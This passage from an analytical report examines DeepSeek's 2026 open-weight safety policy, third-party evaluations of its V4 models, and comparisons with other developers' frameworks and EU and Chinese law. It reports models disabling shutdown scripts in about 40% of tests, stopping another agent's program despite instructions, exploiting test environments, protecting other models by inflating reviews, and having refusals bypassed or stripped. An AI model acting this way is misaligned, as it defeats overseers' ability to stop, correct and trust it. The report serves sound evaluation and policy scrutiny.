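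| Loss of control | Rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

The manipulation result shows why evaluators need to measure capability and propensity separately. Between April and August, V4 Pro became worse at covert manipulation and much more likely to avoid harmful persuasion. It was fairly poor at manipulation by then, but it still avoided harmful persuasion clearly less often than the other models did.

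In a typical shutdown test, a model works through a list of tasks on a computer and learns that a script will soon switch it off. If the model edits the script to disable it, evaluators count that as resistance. The guardrails prevented about 70% of these edits in Concordia's tests, but someone who downloads V4 Pro and runs it unmodified would get the version with the 40% rate.

V4 Pro did worst when evaluators tried to get past its safeguards. Its safety scores, out of 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points under attacks that adapted to its responses. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Suppose a model scores 40 under attack and guardrails add 30 points. It would then score 70 under attack on the hosted service, but only 40 as a downloaded copy running without the guardrails.

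Subtracting one range from the other would be a mistake, because the area with the largest fall may not be the area with the largest recovery. If safety in some area fell by 65 points and guardrails restored 18.2, even the hosted model would remain almost 47 points less safe under attack. If they restored 47.3, it would remain about 18 points less safe.

### How far to trust the results

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, which is an obvious reason to doubt the findings. The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia. These terms rule out the crudest kinds of pressure, but the evaluator could still hope for a second contract. It had also co-written the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines.

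The unflattering results are easier to believe, since a firm trying to please its client would be unlikely to publicize a 40% rate of shutdown resistance. The finding that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities are below those of the best models in every area deserves the most suspicion, because DeepSeek could use it to justify publishing the weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, provided a partial independent check. CAISI (2026) tested the April version of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. On one benchmark of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

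CAISI's work supports the claim that V4 Pro trailed the frontier, at least in April and at least in hacking. As an American agency, CAISI may have its own reasons to find a Chinese model behind, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It measured only capability and cost, so its work can't be used to check the findings on safeguards and shutdown.

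Test awareness casts more doubt on the shutdown figure than on any other. Concordia saw such awareness frequently on some standard benchmarks, including one for shutdown resistance, and warned readers to interpret those results carefully. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be lower or higher than 40%, but the test does show that V4 Pro can disable a shutdown script.

The evaluators also noticed that V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers directly, or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, instead of solving the task. They found few exact shortcuts, so the effect on the scores is probably small. Any effect would mostly make V4 Pro look more capable than it is, which would strengthen the conclusion that it trails its rivals. The behaviour is still a bad sign, because a business that gives an agent access to its network would not want it to look for ways around the network's rules.

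Concordia describes its method as black-box testing, so it presumably did not retrain the weights the way OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Its results may therefore understate what a hostile expert could get out of the model.

### Why V4 Pro would probably be in L1

Concordia placed V4 Pro 0813 below both the best open-weight model and the best proprietary one in all five areas. If the policy's tiers follow capability, as they probably do, V4 Pro would be in L1 in all four of the policy's domains. L1 is the tier for models weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may have reached a different result internally.

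Comparing V4 Pro with only a few rivals does not weaken the inference much, because adding more open models could only raise the top score, which V4 Pro is already below. The result could change if DeepSeek assessed each ability within a domain separately, since V4 Pro might lead in one, such as laboratory troubleshooting.

The April version might have been in a higher tier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated yet, in hacking as well as in the other four subjects. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so V4 Pro may have matched or beaten the strongest downloadable model in the cyberattack domain when it came out, which would have put it in L2. By November a newer version was behind, apparently because rivals had published stronger models. The two evaluators used different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the model line probably fell from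 L2 to L1 without getting worse at hacking.

The choice of tests could also move a model between tiers. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looked about as capable as leading American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek benefits from tests that make its model look strong at a product launch, but from tests that make it look weak when assigning a tier. Anyone who later sees both sets of results should check whether the company used the same tests for each.

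If the tiers follow risk instead, as Cheng's wording implies, V4 Pro's tier is less clear. Because it readily attempts harmful persuasion, it could be riskier than an open model that persuades better but usually refuses. It might then be in L2 for harmful manipulation and need a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval.

### Would an L1 review catch the shutdown behaviour?

DeepSeek's evaluators would probably find the shutdown behaviour, because the guardrail-free test covers loss of control. If they included a shutdown scenario, they should see a rate closer to 40% than to 12%.

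It is much less certain that they would act on it. An L1 model needs only what Liu calls the applicable safety assessments, so its release would stop only if someone judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The press accounts mention no rate of shutdown resistance that would count as unacceptable.

There is a reasonable case for releasing the model anyway, because V4 Pro has limited ability to copy itself or to act covertly for long. If it disables a shutdown script, its operator can stop the program another way or cut the power. That is more reassuring for a researcher sitting next to the machine than for a company that leaves fifty agents working overnight with access to its customer accounts and relies on a script to stop them if something goes wrong.

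A month earlier, in October, a second organisation had found similar behaviour in a different model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report, the Beijing safety organisation Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek had released on 17 October. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The main figures are almost the same as Concordia's, so the two tests are easy to confuse.

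Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or private access. It was one of the two firms that tested Hy4 for Tencent, so it has commercial ties to a DeepSeek competitor. The 39% and 40% figures are close partly by luck, since the models and the tests differed. But two organisations found the same kind of behaviour in related models, so a mistake in one test is a less likely explanation. In both sets of tests, the models also identified the situation as an evaluation, which weakens both results.

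In Fangcun's tests, the rate dropped to 2% when researchers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. This suggests that the model was mostly trying to complete its task and had no strong aim of staying switched on. The researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". But instructions did not always work. AsiaOne reports that in a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

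DeepSeek's model card could tell people who run agents to include an explicit instruction to permit shutdown. The instruction would be easy to add and would work on a downloaded copy, unlike a guardrail on DeepSeek's servers. Evaluators would first have to check that it works for V4 Pro as well as for V4.1 Flash. An L1 review that measured shutdown resistance with and without the instruction would give users practical guidance even if it did not block the release.

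Other companies' models also show behaviour of this kind. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, including DeepSeek's V3.1 and others from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a related tendency to protect other AI models from shutdown. All seven did so at significant rates, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). A model might, for example, inflate another model's performance review to keep it running.

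The policy classifies models by comparing them with reference sets, so if every model in those sets resists shutdown about as often as DeepSeek's does, the behaviour will look normal. An evaluator would notice the problem only by asking whether a 40% rate is acceptable in itself, and the policy leaves that kind of question mainly to the red-line analysis.

### Would it catch weak resistance to misuse?

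Weak resistance to attack is easier to miss than shutdown resistance, because a model can look very safe until someone tries to get past its refusals. The American research group FAR.AI tested the April version of V4 Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every harmful request made directly, but attacks requiring little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

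A test without guardrails that used only direct requests would therefore have given this model a perfect score for refusals. DeepSeek's evaluators also need to attack the model's own safeguards, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether the policy requires this for L1.

The August version may be better, but a fall of 40 to 65 points is still large. Concordia found that safety had improved substantially since April. But Struppek and colleagues used different attacks and scoring, so their results can't show how much of that improvement was in resistance to attack.

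People who hold the weights can also alter the model. Prime Intellect, which hosts models for customers, reports in *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) that an altered copy of V4.1 Flash refused one of 100 test prompts, while the original refused 98. The altered copy did just as well on capability tests.

If an L1 review did find weak safeguards, the same difficulty would arise as with shutdown. The reported rules set no minimum level of resistance, so the evaluators could record the result in the model card and still publish the weights.

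### Low capability and low deployment risk

Concordia emphasises that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk once people use it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leading hosted model could usefully help with 90% of an attacker's requests but refuses 95% of them, while a weaker downloadable model could help with 60% and refuses only 10%. If each model refuses easy and hard requests at the same rate, the attacker gets useful help with 4.5% of requests from the stronger model and 54% from the weaker one.

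By the marginal-risk argument, V4 Pro gives professional criminals little extra help, because they could download a stronger open model and remove its refusals. The argument is weaker for amateurs, who may use whichever model complies first. To measure the added danger from amateurs, evaluators would need to compare how well V4 Pro and other downloadable models resist misuse without guardrails. In Concordia's summary, V4 Pro with guardrails did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models, but people download the version without them.

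The argument fails for shutdown resistance, because no attacker is involved. A company that wants an agent to process invoices will choose a model that is cheap and good enough, even if a more capable one exists. DeepSeek's models suit such a customer. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release, according to Fangcun figures reported by AsiaOne. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there that week.

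The harm from a fault like this depends heavily on how many people run the model and what they let it do. A very popular model could cause more trouble by ignoring shutdown commands than a more capable model that few people use, but the popular model's tier would not reflect this.

DeepSeek could fix much of this without slowing every L1 release. It could set limits for a few behaviours in advance and send any model that exceeds one to the ethics committee, whatever its tier. If the limit for disabling shutdown scripts without guardrails had been 10%, V4 Pro 0813 would have gone to the committee. The members might still have approved it, perhaps with a recommended instruction in the model card, but they would have had to give a reason.

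## How the conditions compare with other developers' rules and with the law

DeepSeek's tiers move when a rival releases a stronger model, while the large American developers mostly use limits that do not. The policy is more like the statements of other Chinese developers that publish weights, and parts of its wording closely match the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### The American frameworks

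OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. The companies revise these frameworks often (Meta published a successor to its own in 2026), so current wording may differ from the dated versions in the table.

| Company and version | Thresholds | Open weights | Who decides | What it publishes |
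|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (December 2026) | Relative tiers, then red lines for L2 and L3 | Separate assessment and conditions | Internal ethics committee, for L2 and L3 | Policy summary (reportedly removed) and model cards |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Mostly absolute | No separate tiers | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Test results and safeguards for major releases |
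| Anthropic (February 2026) | Mostly absolute | No route for publishing weights | Chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Regular risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Mostly absolute | No separate tiers | Internal safety councils | Model cards and safety reports |
| Meta (February 2025) | Absolute outcomes, with a relative element | Written with open release in mind | Senior managers | The framework and documents on individual models |

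OpenAI's High level in biology shows how the two kinds of threshold differ. If ten competitors published models that gave novices meaningful help with known biological threats, OpenAI's next model with that ability would still be at High, while DeepSeek's could be in L1. OpenAI also asks whether a harm would have been possible with tools available around 2021. Because that date is fixed, the comparison includes the combined effect of many small additions.

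The American developers' rules also depend partly on what else is available. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, although it must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's top threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model may no longer meet it once another tool could enable the same catastrophe.

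Developers of open models have a practical reason to prefer relative rules, which compare a model with its rivals, although such rules don't make a dangerous model any safer. When a hosted model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI can add filters and account checks and keep selling it. DeepSeek can't attach those safeguards to a file of weights, so an absolute threshold would more often stop it from releasing the weights at all.

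Of the five companies, only DeepSeek sets separate tiers for open weights, but this doesn't guarantee harder tests. OpenAI had no such tiers when it prepared gpt-oss, yet it ran the hostile retraining test that DeepSeek's policy may lack. Google DeepMind publishes its Gemma models without special thresholds. Its framework recommends stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous, but that protection can hardly apply to weights the company offers for download.

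On paper, DeepSeek's committee has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A DeepSeek executive who wanted to publish an L2 model against the committee's wishes would have to break a written rule, while an OpenAI executive in a similar position would only have to reject advice.

Anthropic publishes the most, with risk reports every few months. In the same version of its framework, it dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. Outsiders could see the change because both versions were public. If DeepSeek keeps its summary offline, it could weaken a condition without outsiders noticing.

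The companies also disagree about which dangers to include. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. DeepSeek's policy covers harmful manipulation, so it is broader than OpenAI's framework in this respect.

### What Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba changed

Three of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors have recently tried to make their models less useful to hackers. Moonshot AI announced its measures on 24 October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping the model's general programming skills.

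Moonshot compared the result with a similar version that lacked these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered version scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But a model that succeeds four times out of five would still greatly help an attacker, who can retry after a failure. The filtered version also scored higher than its predecessor, so the filter slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking ability but didn't reverse it.

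The base model may also have kept some of the hacking knowledge that Moonshot wanted to leave out. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could filter only the new training data, not what the base had already learned. The reduction would then be easier to undo than one achieved by filtering the data from the start.

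Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this threshold is relative, because the frontier moves. It is also looser than DeepSeek's, because it doesn't cover models that only equal the frontier, and DeepSeek would put those in L3.

Moonshot's filtering could keep DeepSeek's own rule stricter, because DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with the strongest open model. If K3.1 Pro were the strongest open model at hacking, a DeepSeek model that scored 85% on the same test would be above it and therefore in L2 or L3. If Moonshot had published the unfiltered version instead, the same DeepSeek model would be in L1.

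Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The company had filtered out training material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Defenders need these skills too. A bank may hire penetration testers to break into its network before criminals do, for example, and Hy4 would probably be less helpful to those testers.

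InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) reports that Tencent's security staff found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of people breaking into software, and that their tests suggested it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards (similar to model cards) in the following days.

The safety part of that announcement concentrates on cybersecurity and biology. Elsewhere, Tencent promotes Hy4 as entering the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement" and reports that the model optimised training infrastructure for smaller models. DeepSeek counts self-improvement under loss of control, so its evaluators would have to examine such work as a possible danger.

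Alibaba went further and kept the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched the model on 16 November. It removed data meant to improve attack skills but kept data for finding and fixing flaws, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Alibaba sells access to the model, so it had a commercial reason to withhold the weights as well as a possible safety reason. It still publishes the weights of smaller models, including the one it released in early December.

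A Chinese developer had also held back weights for safety before. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

These companies described what they did to particular models, while DeepSeek described how it would decide about any model. The two approaches would work well together. Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions is the kind of evidence a red-line analysis needs, and a general policy would require Moonshot to consider risks other than hacking.

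### Whether the policy is China's first for open weights

ChinaTechNews repeats a description of the policy as China's first on frontier AI risk designed specifically for open weights, but does not name its source. The claim is too broad. The guide by Tse and colleagues came out a month earlier, deals specifically with open-weight models, and has a Chinese developer, Z.AI, behind it. DeepSeek's policy also covers hosted services.

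It is more plausible that DeepSeek is only the first Chinese developer to publish general rules on when it will withhold its own weights. The guide recommends what developers should do, and Moonshot's statement about the frontier sets a single aim in one domain. METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety policies included no Chinese company, which fits this claim but doesn't prove it.

### The European code of practice

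Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

DeepSeek's domains are the same except that they leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. The red lines in Framework 2.0, which DeepSeek consulted, also leave them out. Signatories of the code must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, while DeepSeek's reported list has only four domains.

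Even the code's definitions are similar to DeepSeek's. Both documents divide the making and use of weapons into the same six stages, from design to use. They define loss of control in almost the same terms, with nearly the same examples. Both call for a safety margin and name the same threats to the weights, including theft.

So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek's drafters had probably read the code or something partly based on it. But copying a definition doesn't show that DeepSeek was obeying a law, and no press account reports that European rules led it to write the policy.

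The code contains a test like the one for L1. It doesn't require signatories to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief could download the better one.

The code is stricter about judging whether a model's risk is acceptable. A developer may do less work on a model that is similarly safe to an existing one, but only if the existing model meets conditions for safety and the developer knows enough about it to compare the two. As reported in the press, DeepSeek's L1 rule has no such condition, so a model can set the threshold even if nobody has assessed its safety. Adopting the European condition would do much to prevent a careless rival from raising the threshold.

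DeepSeek was not among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission listed in August 2025, and the press accounts of the policy don't mention a later signature. If it signed, it would have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including its reasons for accepting that risk. The office could then examine the safety margin.

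### Duties under the AI Act

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to DeepSeek if it offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act spares open-source developers some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk. The developer must then:

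- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per active weight for each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and a successor that needed a little over three times as many would cross the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't.

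DeepSeek's tiers don't affect a model's duties under European law. A model could be in L1 in every domain and still have the full set of duties, because a stronger open model elsewhere wouldn't reduce the computing power DeepSeek had used. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but after an open release neither the Commission nor DeepSeek could recall the copies.

European organisations subject to the Act may also need to run their own safety tests before using DeepSeek's weights in high-risk applications, according to ChinaTechNews.

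### Chinese rules and voluntary commitments

In China, the rules closest to DeepSeek's ethics committee are the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023. These binding measures require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a review committee with at least seven members. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI.

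DeepSeek's committee meets the minimum size, but the 2023 measures also require members from outside the organisation. Guancha mentions outsiders only as invited experts, who may not count as members. The committee therefore seems to fall short, unless the press accounts left out a permanent outside member or DeepSeek is relying on different rules.

The measures also require at least two-thirds of the members present to agree to a decision. With seven present, that means five votes, so four members who favor a release could not overrule the other three. It's unclear whether this rule covers publishing weights, because the measures govern research activities and a release may not count as one. If a release doesn't count, DeepSeek has given its committee a power that the measures did not require.

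China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to DeepSeek's public services in the country. They regulate content and require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. They suit a website or app better than model weights that someone runs privately.

The national AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance, so DeepSeek would face no penalty under the framework itself for ignoring it. Version 2.0, which a standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of human control, help with weapons and the safety of open-source models. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the Framework 2.0 behind DeepSeek's red lines.

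In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work. The 2026 policy is much more detailed, especially about when to withhold a model.

| Document | Whether it binds DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Ethics review measures (2023) | Yes, for the research they cover |
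| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| Industry safety commitments (2024) | Voluntary, but DeepSeek signed them |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No, it is guidance |
| Chinese export controls (October 2026 draft) | No, not as a draft |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models it offers in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Only if it signs |
| DeepSeek's own policy | Only as a commitment it can change |

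The draft export controls could matter most for open weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, they would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Many general-purpose models can find vulnerabilities, and anything DeepSeek posts for public download is immediately available abroad. If officials classified such a model as a restricted tool, the controls could block a release that the ethics committee had approved.

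### The policy and the events of autumn 2026

In the autumn before DeepSeek's policy came out, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. But a ChinaTechNews headline of 20 October reported that Washington had ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek. No press account links the policy to the talks or the ban, though a safety policy might help DeepSeek reassure foreign customers.

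Two American companies had slowed their own work. Liu reports that on 18 November OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to deployment and disclosed that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for better safeguards. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI systems that help build more capable ones.

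Guancha and Liu mention these events alongside DeepSeek's policy as signs that leading companies are paying more attention to risk. That is a fair description of a trend, but it isn't evidence that one company prompted another. Amodei's essay appeared three days before the policy, which left little time to influence a 12-page document. OpenAI's post appeared two weeks before the policy. The policy closely follows a passage in a guide from November, so DeepSeek may still have been working on the text when the post came out and could have read it, but nobody has reported any borrowing from OpenAI.

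Cyberattacks are a more plausible common influence on the Chinese developers. Reuters reported that Tencent released Hy4 after a series of AI-driven attacks around the world raised concern about advanced models, and Moonshot announced its curbs amid similar fears. DeepSeek may have had the same worry, but the attacks would not explain why its policy also covers biology, manipulation and loss of control, so the earlier frameworks better explain most of its contents.

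The American pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training, while DeepSeek's main conditions, its tiers, determine what happens to a model that already exists. The press accounts mention no test result that would force DeepSeek to stop training. It could therefore finish an L3 model, keep the weights private and use the model to help develop the next one, which is the kind of acceleration Amodei wants to limit.
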